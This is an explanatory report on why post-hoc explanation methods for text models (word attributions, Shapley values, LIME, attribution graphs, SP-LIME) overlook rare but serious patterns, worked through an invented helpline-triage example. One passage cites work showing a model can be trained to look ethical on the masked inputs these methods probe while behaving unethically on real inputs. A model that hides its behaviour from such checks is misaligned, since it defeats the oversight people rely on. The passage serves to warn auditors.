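# Why post-hoc explanations of text models miss rare but important patterns, and what that means for understanding a model broadly

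## Post-hoc explanations of text models, and what makes a pattern rare or important

A post-hoc explanation describes what a trained text model does, or what happens inside it, without changing the model. Developers use these explanations to find faults, and auditors use them to check past decisions. Most are short because people have to read them, so they leave out most of a large model. They usually include patterns that occur often or have a strong effect in the texts the investigator examined. A rare pattern can be left out even if someone is seriously harmed each time it occurs.

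### What a text model computes

A text model is a function from text to numbers. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The model transforms these lists through a series of layers, using parameters learned in training. Researchers call the intermediate results activations. A classifier returns a probability for each of a few labels. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, returns a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

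Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) use a film-review classifier as an example in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of explanation methods. The model correctly gives "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" a 0.91 probability of being positive, but wrongly gives "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" only a 0.18 probability of being negative. These probabilities don't explain why the model made either prediction. A person could find the reasons in a linear regression by reading its handful of parameters, or in a decision tree by following the branches. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) observe in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* that neither experts nor laypeople can understand deep networks, which have up to billions of parameters.

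Post-hoc methods explain a model after it has been trained, whereas intrinsic interpretability means building models whose structure people can follow. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) classifies most explanation techniques for large language models as post-hoc. These methods are practical because they don't affect the model's performance, and people can apply them to a model that has already failed. Their drawback is that the explanation is separate from the model. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the common weakness of post-hoc methods to their reliance on approximations rather than the model's own computation.

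Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the reasoning behind a prediction. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviews more than 110 explanation methods by that standard. An explanation can be faithful in everything it mentions and still leave out a rare pattern.

### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global explanation covers the whole model. Madsen and colleagues add a middle category for explanations of a single output class, and they also sort methods by the information each provides. The table summarizes their scheme.

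| Kind | Scope | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|
| Input words | one prediction | a score for each word, or a shortlist of the words that mattered most |
| Examples | one prediction | an altered text that changes the prediction, or the training texts that influenced it |
| Natural language | one prediction | a sentence that offers a reason |
| Concepts | one output class | the effect on that class of an idea such as a film's genre |
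| Representative cases | whole model | a few predictions, each with its local explanation, that stand for the rest |
| Vocabulary and grammar | whole model | how the model relates words to each other, and what linguistic information it uses |
| Rules | whole model | statements such as "swapping this word for that one often flips the label" |

Later work has extended the list. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) adds a third level to local and global explanation: mechanistic interpretability, the search for the internal structures that produce a model's outputs. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) includes in local explanations the reasons a chatbot writes when a user adds "Explain your answer" to a request. Whether those reasons are post-hoc depends on the definition. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) classes them as intrinsic,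 although a user can ask for them after training without altering the model.

According to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, language researchers have concentrated on local explanations because they are easier to check, but Madsen and colleagues call them anecdotal. A local explanation of the right text might show a rare pattern plainly, but somebody has to pick that text. Local findings are also hard to combine into an account of a model's overall behaviour. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* makes this point about experiments that alter one internal component and measure the effect, even though their individual results are precise.

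Luo and colleagues adopt a strong definition of a "global" explanation, under which a person understands "the whole logic of a model" and can follow the reasoning to every possible outcome. They add that this often requires a special kind of model, or major changes to an existing one. Most methods called global give a weaker explanation that describes the model's behaviour across many inputs, so it depends on which inputs are used.

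*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) makes the dependence explicit. Let *f* be a classifier and *x* a text with a list of features. For any subset *K* of the features, let *s*(*K*, *x*) be the probability that the output of *f* stays the same when the features outside *K* change. A local explanation of *x* is the subset of at most *k* features with the highest *s*(*K*, *x*). A global explanation is the subset with the highest average *s*(*K*, *x*) over texts drawn at random from a distribution *D*. In the paper's loan example, income alone may determine the decision for one applicant but explain little about applicants in general, if the model's decisions depend on combinations of features.

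By definition, an average over *D* weights each kind of text by its frequency in *D*. In practice, investigators don't have *D* itself, so they compute the explanation on a finite collection of texts, their reference data. The paper warns that when texts have many features, any such collection covers a negligible fraction of the possible inputs, and that an explanation fitted to it may fail to capture the model's true logic.

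### Why explanations select

The limit *k* keeps explanations manageable for readers. If each feature can take *c* values, *k* features can combine in *c*^*k* ways, so three yes-or-no features give 8 combinations and ten give 1,024. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* links this growth to the limits of working memory.

People keep within similar limits when they explain things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that people rarely expect a complete cause. They pick "one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number of causes". One of his examples is a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident. Its causal chain contains over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant, but people explaining the accident mention only a few.

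Selection is therefore a purpose of explanation as well as a source of omission. An explanation that left nothing out would amount to printing all the model's parameters, which Madsen and colleagues give as an example of a global explanation at the lowest level of abstraction. They quote Miller's phrase and conclude that an explanation fit for human readers cannot reflect the model perfectly. Calderon and Reichart define explanation as extracting insights about a system and then communicating them, and they place filtering and selecting in the communication step. On that account, a rare pattern can be lost because extraction misses it or because communication leaves it out.

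When people explain an event, however, they often mention what was unusual. Asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, people find "because of faulty seals" a better answer than "there was oxygen in the atmosphere". Both were necessary, but oxygen is present at every launch and faulty seals are not, so a program that ranked causes by how often they are present would put the oxygen first. Miller's evidence mostly concerns explanations of single events, and it does not show what people want from a summary of a whole system. Abnormality is also not quite the same as low probability. In the experiments on the car accident, people who imagined how it might have gone otherwise did not simply undo the least likely event.

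Miller also reports an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, who gave people explanations of song recommendations that varied in soundness (whether the explanation is correct) and completeness (whether it identifies all the causes). Explanations with both qualities produced the best understanding, but their benefits were smaller relative to their drawbacks. Complete but partly incorrect explanations improved understanding more than correct but incomplete ones, so Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more. They advised making explanations sound and complete without overwhelming the reader, though Miller notes that the last goal conflicts with the other two. This conflict must be sharper for a language model, because an explanation of one has far more to leave out than an explanation of a song recommender.

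### Rarity and importance

Here, a pattern is a regularity in the model of the form "when the input has this property, the model does that". Its rarity is measured by the share of the reference data that has the triggering property. If 20 texts in a collection of 200,000 have it, the share is 1 in 10,000. Its importance is how serious the consequences are when the pattern operates, however seldom that happens. This definition leaves out frequency because multiplying seriousness by frequency would make a pattern less important simply for being rare, which would hide the problem this report examines. That product may well be the better measure for deciding which fault to repair first.

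A pattern's rarity and its importance vary independently. A film-review classifier might give very slightly higher scores to all reviews that end in an exclamation mark, which is a common but trivial pattern, or misjudge reviews that mention one forgotten director, which is a rare and trivial one. If a hospital triage model underrated chest pain in all women, the pattern would be common and serious. If it underrated chest pain only in patients who used a certain dialect word for it, the pattern would be rare but just as serious for each of those patients.

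Real traffic contains inputs that are both rare and serious. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% showed possible signs of an emergency involving psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, these shares amount to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

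OpenAI cautioned that its estimates might change materially, because small differences in method have a large effect on such small numbers. It compared the difficulty to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, then among a million people it will flag 99 of the 100 who are sick and 9,999 who are healthy.

The same announcement shows how much rarity depends on the reference data. To test its model, OpenAI assembled more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, selected because they were likely to draw out bad responses. In its automated grading, the updated GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI added that these error rates do not represent average traffic. Such conversations make up the whole test set but only a tiny share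 of what users send.

### The helpline example

An invented example lets us follow one rare pattern through several kinds of explanation. A helpline receives 50,000 messages a day, and a model sorts them as urgent or not urgent. It gives each message a score, usually between 0 and 1, and staff answer the highest-scoring messages first.

In the example, the word "alone" occurs in 1 message in 10 and shifts the model's score by 0.3 towards "urgent". A regional phrase occurs in only 1 message in 10,000 but shifts the score by 0.9 towards "not urgent", regardless of the rest of the message. A message that would have scored 0.95 without the phrase scores 0.05 with it and goes to the back of the queue.

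On an average day, the word "alone" affects 5,000 messages and the regional phrase affects five. If each message comes from a different person, the phrase affects about 1,800 people a year. Not all of them will be in danger, but for those who are, the model has cancelled nearly everything else they wrote.

### Four meanings of "rare"

Discussions of rare patterns often fail to distinguish four things, which the helpline example helps to separate. The regional phrase is a rare input, which is the meaning of "rare" defined above.

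A feature inside the model can also be rare, meaning it is seldom active. A feature is a property of text that the model represents internally, and researchers often treat it as a direction in the activations. The regional phrase may not have its own feature. The model might represent it by combining common features, such as one for informal speech and one for place names, and a search for seldom-active features would then miss it. A seldom-active feature may also have no effect on the model's output. Lyu and colleagues stress that a model may not use everything it encodes. For example, a translation model may encode a sentence's grammar without using it to translate.

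Rare outputs pose a different problem because ordinary inputs can produce them. Chatbots usually pick each next token partly at random, so the same question can get a harmless answer thousands of times and a dangerous one once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Suppose that chance is one in ten million for every query. A trial of 10,000 queries will almost certainly show nothing, but a billion queries in public use will produce about 100 cases. Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probabilities in a small test grow predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behaviour at up to 1,000 times the volume they had tested. The helpline model's faulty output, by contrast, is "not urgent", a label it gives routinely, so watching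 for strange outputs would not reveal the fault.

People also call a pattern rare when they mean that they did not expect it. Surprise depends on the investigator, so a surprising pattern may operate constantly. Madsen and colleagues describe an example from language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. BERT, an early language model, scored 83% on a standard set of sentence pairs. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models were relying on shortcuts such as shared words, so they wrote pairs in which the sentences share words but the first does not imply the second, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". BERT's accuracy on pairs of that type was 17%. It presumably used the shortcut on many ordinary pairs too, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer because overlap and implication tend to go together. The standard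 set had too few counterexamples to expose it.

A pattern can likewise be common in the training data but rare in the texts people use to inspect the model. Suppose the helpline's developers trained the model partly on an archive from one regional office, where callers used the phrase in routine questions about opening hours. The phrase appeared there thousands of times, nearly always labeled "not urgent", so the model had ample evidence to learn the link. An investigator who later computes explanations on a few hundred messages from the national line will probably never see the phrase.

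## Why word attributions miss patterns absent from the texts examined

An attribution is a score for how much one part of an input contributed to a model's output. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) reports that researchers usually present these scores as a heatmap over the text or as a list of the most important words. Like other local explanations, attributions usually reveal the helpline model's fault only if the investigator picks a message that contains the regional phrase.

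### How a word gets its score

Attribution methods explain one number at a time, the output *f*(*x*) that a model computes for a text *x*. This number is the score of one label for a classifier, or the probability of one token for a language model. Explaining a generated answer therefore requires repeating the calculation for each of its tokens.

The simplest method leaves out a word *i* and runs the model again:

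score(*i*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*)

Suppose the helpline message, whose score the regional phrase lowers from 0.95 to 0.05, also contains "alone". Treated as one unit, the phrase gets an attribution of 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9. Without "alone", the message would score −0.25 (outputs in this example can fall below zero), so "alone" gets an attribution of 0.05 − (−0.25) = +0.3. The phrase has three times the effect, so a heatmap would give it the strongest color.

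Gradient methods replace the deletion with a derivative, which measures how fast the output changes when the input changes very slightly:

score(*i*) = ‖∂*f*(*x*) / ∂*x*ᵢ‖

Here *x*ᵢ is the list of numbers that represents word *i*, and the double bars combine the derivatives with respect to those numbers into a single size. Madsen and colleagues point out that this size has no sign, so readers can't tell whether a word raised or lowered the output. The derivative is also a poor guide to the effect of large changes. If a phrase has already lowered the output to its minimum, changing the phrase slightly doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the derivatives along a path from an uninformative text, such as a row of padding tokens, to the real one. This avoids many of these zeros, but Madsen and colleagues report that the method's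 faithfulness on text varies by task.

LIME fits a simple model to the behaviour of the real one around a single text. A program makes *k* copies of the text, masks random words in each, runs the model on all of them, and finds the weights *w* that minimize

(1/*k*) Σⱼ (*f*(*z*ⱼ) − *w*₀ − *w* · *z*ⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ|

Each *z*ⱼ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words copy *j* kept, and the weight *w*ᵢ is the score of word *i*. The last term penalizes large weights and sets many small ones to exactly zero. Madsen and colleagues describe a variant with the same penalty that fits a logistic curve instead of a straight line. They consider the resulting short list of words an advantage for readers, but it leaves out weak contributions.

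Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output when word *i* arrives:

score(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*T* − |*S*| − 1)! / *T*! ] × [ *f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other words, |*S*| is the number of words in the set, and *T* is the number of words in the text. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before *i*. A message of 40 words has 2⁴⁰ subsets, more than a trillion, so software has to approximate the sum. The common approximation, Kernel SHAP, joins words into larger units and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs for different combinations of these units.

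In the helpline model the effects of words add up, so leaving words out, computing Shapley values, and fitting a line without LIME's penalty all give −0.9 for the phrase and +0.3 for "alone". The methods give different values only when words interact.

### Why the choice of texts matters most

These formulas don't depend on how often callers use a phrase. If only five people a day write it, it still gets −0.9 in each of their messages, the same as if everyone wrote it. For a strong pattern like this one, rarity causes the problem earlier, when the investigator chooses which messages to explain.

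The methods can't make up for that decision, because they only remove or mask words. LIME and Shapley values draw on a trillion versions of a 40-word message, and none contains a phrase the caller didn't write. Gradients are a partial exception, because the full set of derivatives includes some for words that could have stood in each position. HotFlip uses these to estimate the effect of swapping one token for another. But an attribution reduces the derivatives to one number for each word present.

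An investigator can also score absent words by comparing a message with the average message in the reference data. In a model whose effects add up, the Shapley value of a feature is its effect multiplied by the difference between its value in the message and its average value. The average is 0.1 for "alone" and 0.0001 for the regional phrase. In a message with neither, the absence of "alone" scores 0.3 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.03, and the absence of the phrase scores −0.9 × (0 − 0.0001) = +0.00009. The phrase's effect is three times as large as that of "alone", but the score for its absence is less than a three-hundredth as large.

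### How many texts an investigator needs

Suppose a fraction *p* of all texts contains a phrase, and an investigator draws *n* texts at random. Each text lacks the phrase with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for patterns of different frequencies.

| Texts examined | 1 in 10 ("alone") | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (regional phrase) |
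|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.2% | 74.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| 300 | under 0.01% | 4.9% | 74.1% | 97.0% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 36.8% | 90.5% |
| 3,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 5.0% | 74.1% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 36.8% |
| 30,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 5.0% |

A sample of 30 messages will almost certainly include "alone" and miss the regional phrase. Even with 1,000 messages, the investigator misses the phrase about nine times out of ten. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3/*p* texts, or 30,000, because the chance of missing it in all *n* texts, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, has to fall to 0.05.

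Computing that many attributions is feasible for a small classifier. Leaving out each word of a 40-word message in turn takes 41 runs of the model, so 30,000 messages take 1.23 million runs. Reading the results is harder, because at one minute per heatmap it would take 500 hours. The investigator could average the scores over the whole dataset instead, but averaging also weakens the signal from rare patterns.

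Seeing the phrase once may not be enough either. A single odd heatmap among thousands could be a quirk of one message, so a careful reader would want to see a few more before calling it a pattern. To have a 95% chance of seeing the phrase at least three times, the investigator must examine about 63,000 messages, more than the helpline receives in a day.

These odds assume random sampling, and choosing texts well can improve them greatly. Suppose the investigator uses complaints to find urgent messages that went unanswered, and 1 in 20 of those messages contains the phrase. The chance of missing it in 30 messages then falls from 99.7% to 21%. But if all 30,000 messages come from a region where nobody uses the phrase, the investigator will never see it. Texts collected in the same week or from the same few callers are also less likely to include it than the same number of random texts.

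If an investigator finds no instance of a pattern in *n* random texts, the same arithmetic gives an upper limit on its frequency. A pattern with frequency *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of not appearing in any of them. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a limit of about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 messages without the pattern, the limit is 3 in 1,000, which would be 150 messages a day at the helpline. After 30 messages, it is nearly 1 in 10.

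This limit applies to one pattern that the investigator would have recognized on sight, not to everything the model might do. Suppose the helpline model mishandles a thousand different phrases, each present in 1 message in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 messages will contain about 95 of the phrases and miss about 905. The investigator would learn that the model mishandles unusual phrases, which is valuable, but would not know which others to look for.

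### When a phrase is present but scores low

Attribution can also miss a pattern in a text that contains it. Suppose the helpline model treats a second regional phrase just like the first, and either one is enough to lower the output by 0.9. If a caller uses both, removing one changes nothing because the other still lowers the output by the same amount, so the leave-one-out method gives both phrases a score of zero. The heatmap would then show "alone", at +0.3, as the most important word, even though the two phrases sent the message to the back of the queue.

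Shapley values handle this case better. In half of all orders, the first phrase is added before the second and lowers the output by 0.9. In the other half, it is added later and has no effect. Each phrase therefore averages −0.45. LIME's scores depend on how many words the program masks. If it masks half of them at random, a plain linear fit also gives each phrase −0.45. If it masks only one word in ten, so that the copies stay close to the original, each phrase gets −0.09 and "alone" ranks above both.

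Splitting the credit can also make a phrase look less important than it is. Suppose the regional phrase has four words and works only when all four are present. Removing any one of them restores the score, so the leave-one-out method gives each word −0.9. Shapley values divide the effect and give each word −0.225, which again puts "alone" at the top of a word list. The four scores still add up to −0.9, so a reader who adds them will see the full effect, as will software that treats the phrase as one unit. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports scoring groups more generally. It proves that separate scores for individual features cannot model certain very simple functions of a single group of correlated features, and that scores for groups of features can.

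An investigator who suspects redundancy can remove words in pairs. A 40-word message has 780 pairs, which is manageable, but this check would still miss redundancy among three interchangeable phrases, and the number of combinations grows quickly as more words are removed together.

Redundancy also occurs inside networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical errors in the field, discusses experiments in which researchers disable an internal component and the model's behaviour stays the same because other pathways compensate. A component can therefore cause the output without appearing to matter. The paper recommends more varied interventions as the main remedy, but warns that researchers often can't know in advance which interventions will separate the pathways.

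LIME and SHAP also base their attributions on how the model responds to messages with words masked, which may differ from how it responds to real messages. A dishonest developer could exploit this difference. Madsen and colleagues cite work showing that a model can look ethical on the altered inputs these methods use while behaving unethically on real inputs, and they conclude that the explanations can be trusted only if nobody trained the model with malicious intent.

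### What the impossibility theorems rule out

These failures might look like defects of particular methods that a better formula would fix. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods shares a deeper limit. Methods in this family satisfy two conditions. Under completeness, the scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output over a baseline, meaning the input or inputs used for comparison:

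Σ score(*j*) = *f*(*x*) − average of *f* over the baseline

Under linearity, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.

The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how the output would respond if feature *j* changed by a small amount, at most δ. This person has two hypotheses, for instance that the output stays flat and that it rises, and sees only the attribution. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly accepting the second. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

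specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, so the attribution gives no guaranteed improvement on guessing.

The proof requires that the feature vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline include values outside the small range in question. It also requires a class of models rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

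Two invented models with a single feature show why the result holds. Let the feature's baseline value be 0 and its present value 1. Model A outputs 0.5 everywhere. Model B also outputs 0.5 at 0 and 1, but its output dips between them and is rising steeply at 1. By completeness, the feature's score is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in both models, although a slight increase in the feature would change the output only in model B. The general proof also changes the function outside a small range around the present value, which can produce any score for any behaviour inside that range.

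A score of zero therefore doesn't rule out that a feature matters to the model. This holds for common patterns as much as rare ones, so the theorem doesn't explain why rare patterns in particular are missed. It does mean that even an investigator who has found the right text can't rely on the score alone.

The theorem covers the worst case over a class of models, so an attribution may still be right for a particular model. Most attribution methods recover a linear model correctly, and plain gradients, which are not complete, work perfectly for small enough changes. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. They prove that, for a family of simple one-variable polynomials, the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

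They then tested real networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks for each dataset and explaining 20 examples per network. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

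None of these experiments used text. The formal result also assumes continuous features, although Bilodeau and colleagues state that the same proof would work for discrete features with more than a few values. A word that is either present or absent has only two values, so the theorem as stated doesn't settle whether attributions can answer the question "what would happen if this phrase were gone?" The redundancy example is better evidence of a problem there.

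As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model many times. For one feature, they describe a test with *n* runs that never raises a false alarm and has a sensitivity of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

Here ε is the size of the effect to detect, and *L* is the fastest rate at which the output can change. The sampling calculation is the same as before, with 2ε/(*L*δ) in place of *p*. In their example, detecting a 1% change in output with a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs when ten features can each move by 5%, and that number grows exponentially with the number of features.

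An investigator who already suspects a phrase needs far fewer runs. Adding the regional phrase to 50 ordinary helpline messages and comparing the outputs would expose the fault, but somebody has to think of the phrase first.

### Tracing one prompt through a large model

Word scores reveal little about how a model gets from input to output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs, which trace some of the steps in between. To build these graphs, researchers first train a second network to imitate part of the model's layers using features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a recognizable meaning, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the largest such network had 30 million features.

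The researchers then run one prompt and build a graph of the features that became active. The graph also includes the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs, and error nodes for whatever the second network failed to reproduce. The strength of the link from a feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

link(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is how active *s* is on this prompt and *w*ₛₜ is the weight of the connection. The links into a feature add up to its total input, so the graph is an attribution for every internal step as well as for the output.

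*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph linked "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and then to "say Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead, it answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a heatmap over the word "Dallas", because changing the intermediate step confirmed that the answer depended on it.

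Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they caution that the figure is hard to pin down. The examples they published are successes, which they call a biased sample, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If graphs were also informative for a quarter of the messages with the regional phrase, an investigator sampling at random would need about 120,000 messages, instead of 30,000, for a 95% chance of one informative graph.

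A full graph is also too large to read. Around a hundred features can be active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They calculate each node's influence on the output by multiplying the link strengths along each path and adding up the results, then discard the nodes with the least influence. This typically removes about nine nodes in ten, and the graph then explains 20% less of the behaviour. They give figures for one prompt at four settings. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the remaining graph accounts for.

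| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning removes features that have little effect on this prompt, however common or rare they are elsewhere. It would keep a single feature for the regional phrase with an effect of −0.9. But if the same effect were spread across 30 common features at −0.03 each, pruning might remove them all. The simplified diagrams in the published case studies leave out still more. Ameisen and colleagues write that these diagrams often omit "boring" but necessary parts, such as features for "this is a math problem", and that they did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams explain.

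The graph leaves out some influence. Language models move information between tokens through a mechanism called attention, and the method takes the pattern of attention on each prompt as given without explaining it. In one example, where the model had to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it worked mainly by directing attention. If the helpline's regional phrase worked by drawing attention away from the rest of the message, a graph could show the phrase as unimportant.

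Later tools have made this kind of tracing more accessible. The software package *circuit-tracer*, for example, computes attribution graphs for any model that already has a suitable second network. Other researchers look for circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out a whole task. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* uses a fast but less faithful attribution method to select a promising part of the network, then prunes that part with a slower, more faithful method. This is 46% faster than the baseline algorithms, with no loss of faithfulness. Faster methods let investigators trace more prompts, but the slower step cannot restore a component that the fast step rejected, and investigators can trace a pattern only if a prompt triggers it.

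Ameisen and colleagues also tried to describe connections that hold across all prompts by reading the weights between features directly. Many of the strongest weights joined features that are never active together, so they have no effect. To filter these out, the researchers multiplied each weight by a measure of how active the first feature is when the second is active in a collection of texts. Suppose a feature for the regional phrase feeds a "not urgent" feature, and both are either fully on or off. If the phrase is present in 1 of every 5,000 texts that activate "not urgent", the correction divides the weight of that connection by 5,000, which leaves it close to zero, the value given to connections that never operate.

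## Why summaries of many explanations favour frequent patterns

The correction that shrinks the regional phrase's connection almost to zero is a kind of average over texts. Most global explanations of text models also combine results from many texts. An investigator with attributions for 20,000 helpline messages can't read them all, so a program has to rank the words, pick a few messages, extract rules or write a summary. In each case, how often a pattern occurs affects whether it is kept, even when the attributions are correct.

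### Ranking words by their scores

The simplest global explanation is a list of the words with the highest average attribution:

mean(*j*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*W*ᵢⱼ|

Here *n* is the number of messages and *W*ᵢⱼ is the score of word *j* in message *i*, which is zero if the message doesn't contain the word. The bars denote absolute values, so positive and negative scores don't cancel. If a word has the same effect wherever it occurs, its mean is the share of messages that contain it multiplied by the size of that effect. For "alone" this gives 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which is about 333 times the mean for the regional phrase, treated as one unit (0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009).

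In a typical sample of 20,000 messages, 2,000 contain "alone" and two contain the phrase, so their total scores are 600 and 1.8. A trivial word that shifts the output by 0.01 in 1 message in 100 has a total score of 2, so it outranks the phrase. A larger sample is more likely to include the phrase but doesn't improve its rank, because all the totals grow at the same rate.

The ranking depends on how the program combines the scores:

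| Score for each word, over 20,000 messages | "alone" | Regional phrase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 600 | 1.8 | 333 to 1 |
| Mean over all messages | 0.03 | 0.00009 | 333 to 1 |
| Square root of the total | 24.5 | 1.34 | 18 to 1 |
| Mean over messages that contain it | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 to 3 |
| Largest single score | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 to 3 |

The last two rows put the phrase first, but there are two reasons to use the other summaries. First, the mean over all messages correctly identifies the words that account for most of the model's decisions, which is often what people want to know. Second, noise can fill the top of the last two rankings with false alarms. Suppose the sample contains 20,000 different words that occur only once and have no real effect, and random error gives their scores a standard deviation of 0.3. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 54 of these words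 will score above 0.9 or below −0.9 by chance, and the phrase will be one entry in a list of mostly false alarms. An investigator could still test a list of that length by adding each entry to ordinary messages, but real errors may have more extreme values and make the list much longer.

Researchers often reduce noise by ignoring words that occur only a few times. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) averaged attributions over comments that people had labeled toxic and kept the ten highest-scoring terms that occurred at least 20 times in the training data. The regional phrase would take about 200,000 messages, or four days of helpline traffic, to occur 20 times.

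Inserting one of the ten terms on Ebert and colleagues' list into a non-toxic comment raised the model's predicted probability of toxicity by 0.41 on average. Terms they had chosen by statistical association with the toxic label raised it by 0.31, and a published list of identity terms raised it by only 0.06. The ten terms also occurred 475 times in the toxic test comments, more than the terms on either of the other lists, and Ebert and colleagues describe them as "frequent *and* important for the model". Their method therefore works well for finding strong effects that are also common.

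Frequency can even affect the explanation of a single text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, tried to make gradient scores less noisy by borrowing from similar texts. Their method adds a second term to each word's own score:

new score(*w*) = score(*w*) + λ × (average importance of words like *w* in similar texts)

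The constant λ sets how much the similar texts count. In the paper's example, the gradients for a computer's product description miss the size of its memory, but the gradients for similar descriptions pick it up. The same term would raise the score of "alone", which many similar messages are likely to contain. It would add almost nothing to the score of the regional phrase unless those messages used similar wording, so the phrase could rank lower even in a message where it decided the outcome.

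### Choosing representative examples with SP-LIME

A ranked word list removes the context that might explain why a word matters. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME together with SP-LIME, which shows complete examples instead. The user sets a budget *B*, the number of explanations they are willing to read, and the program chooses *B* texts that together represent the model.

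The program first computes a LIME explanation for every text, which gives the scores *W*ᵢⱼ. It then calculates the importance of each word:

*I*ⱼ = √( Σᵢ |*W*ᵢⱼ| )

Madsen and colleagues print this formula without the square root, but the original paper includes it for text. Next comes the coverage of a set *V* of chosen texts, which is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

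coverage(*V*) = Σⱼ *I*ⱼ, summed over each word *j* with a nonzero score in some text in *V*

Finding the set of texts with the highest coverage takes too much computation for large collections, so the program approximates it greedily. It starts with the text that has the highest coverage alone, then repeatedly adds whichever text increases coverage most, until it has *B* texts. The resulting set always has at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the highest possible coverage.

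Frequency enters through *I*ⱼ because Ribeiro and colleagues wanted features that explain many texts to have higher importance. In their example of five texts and five words, two texts cover every word except one, which they also use to illustrate low importance.

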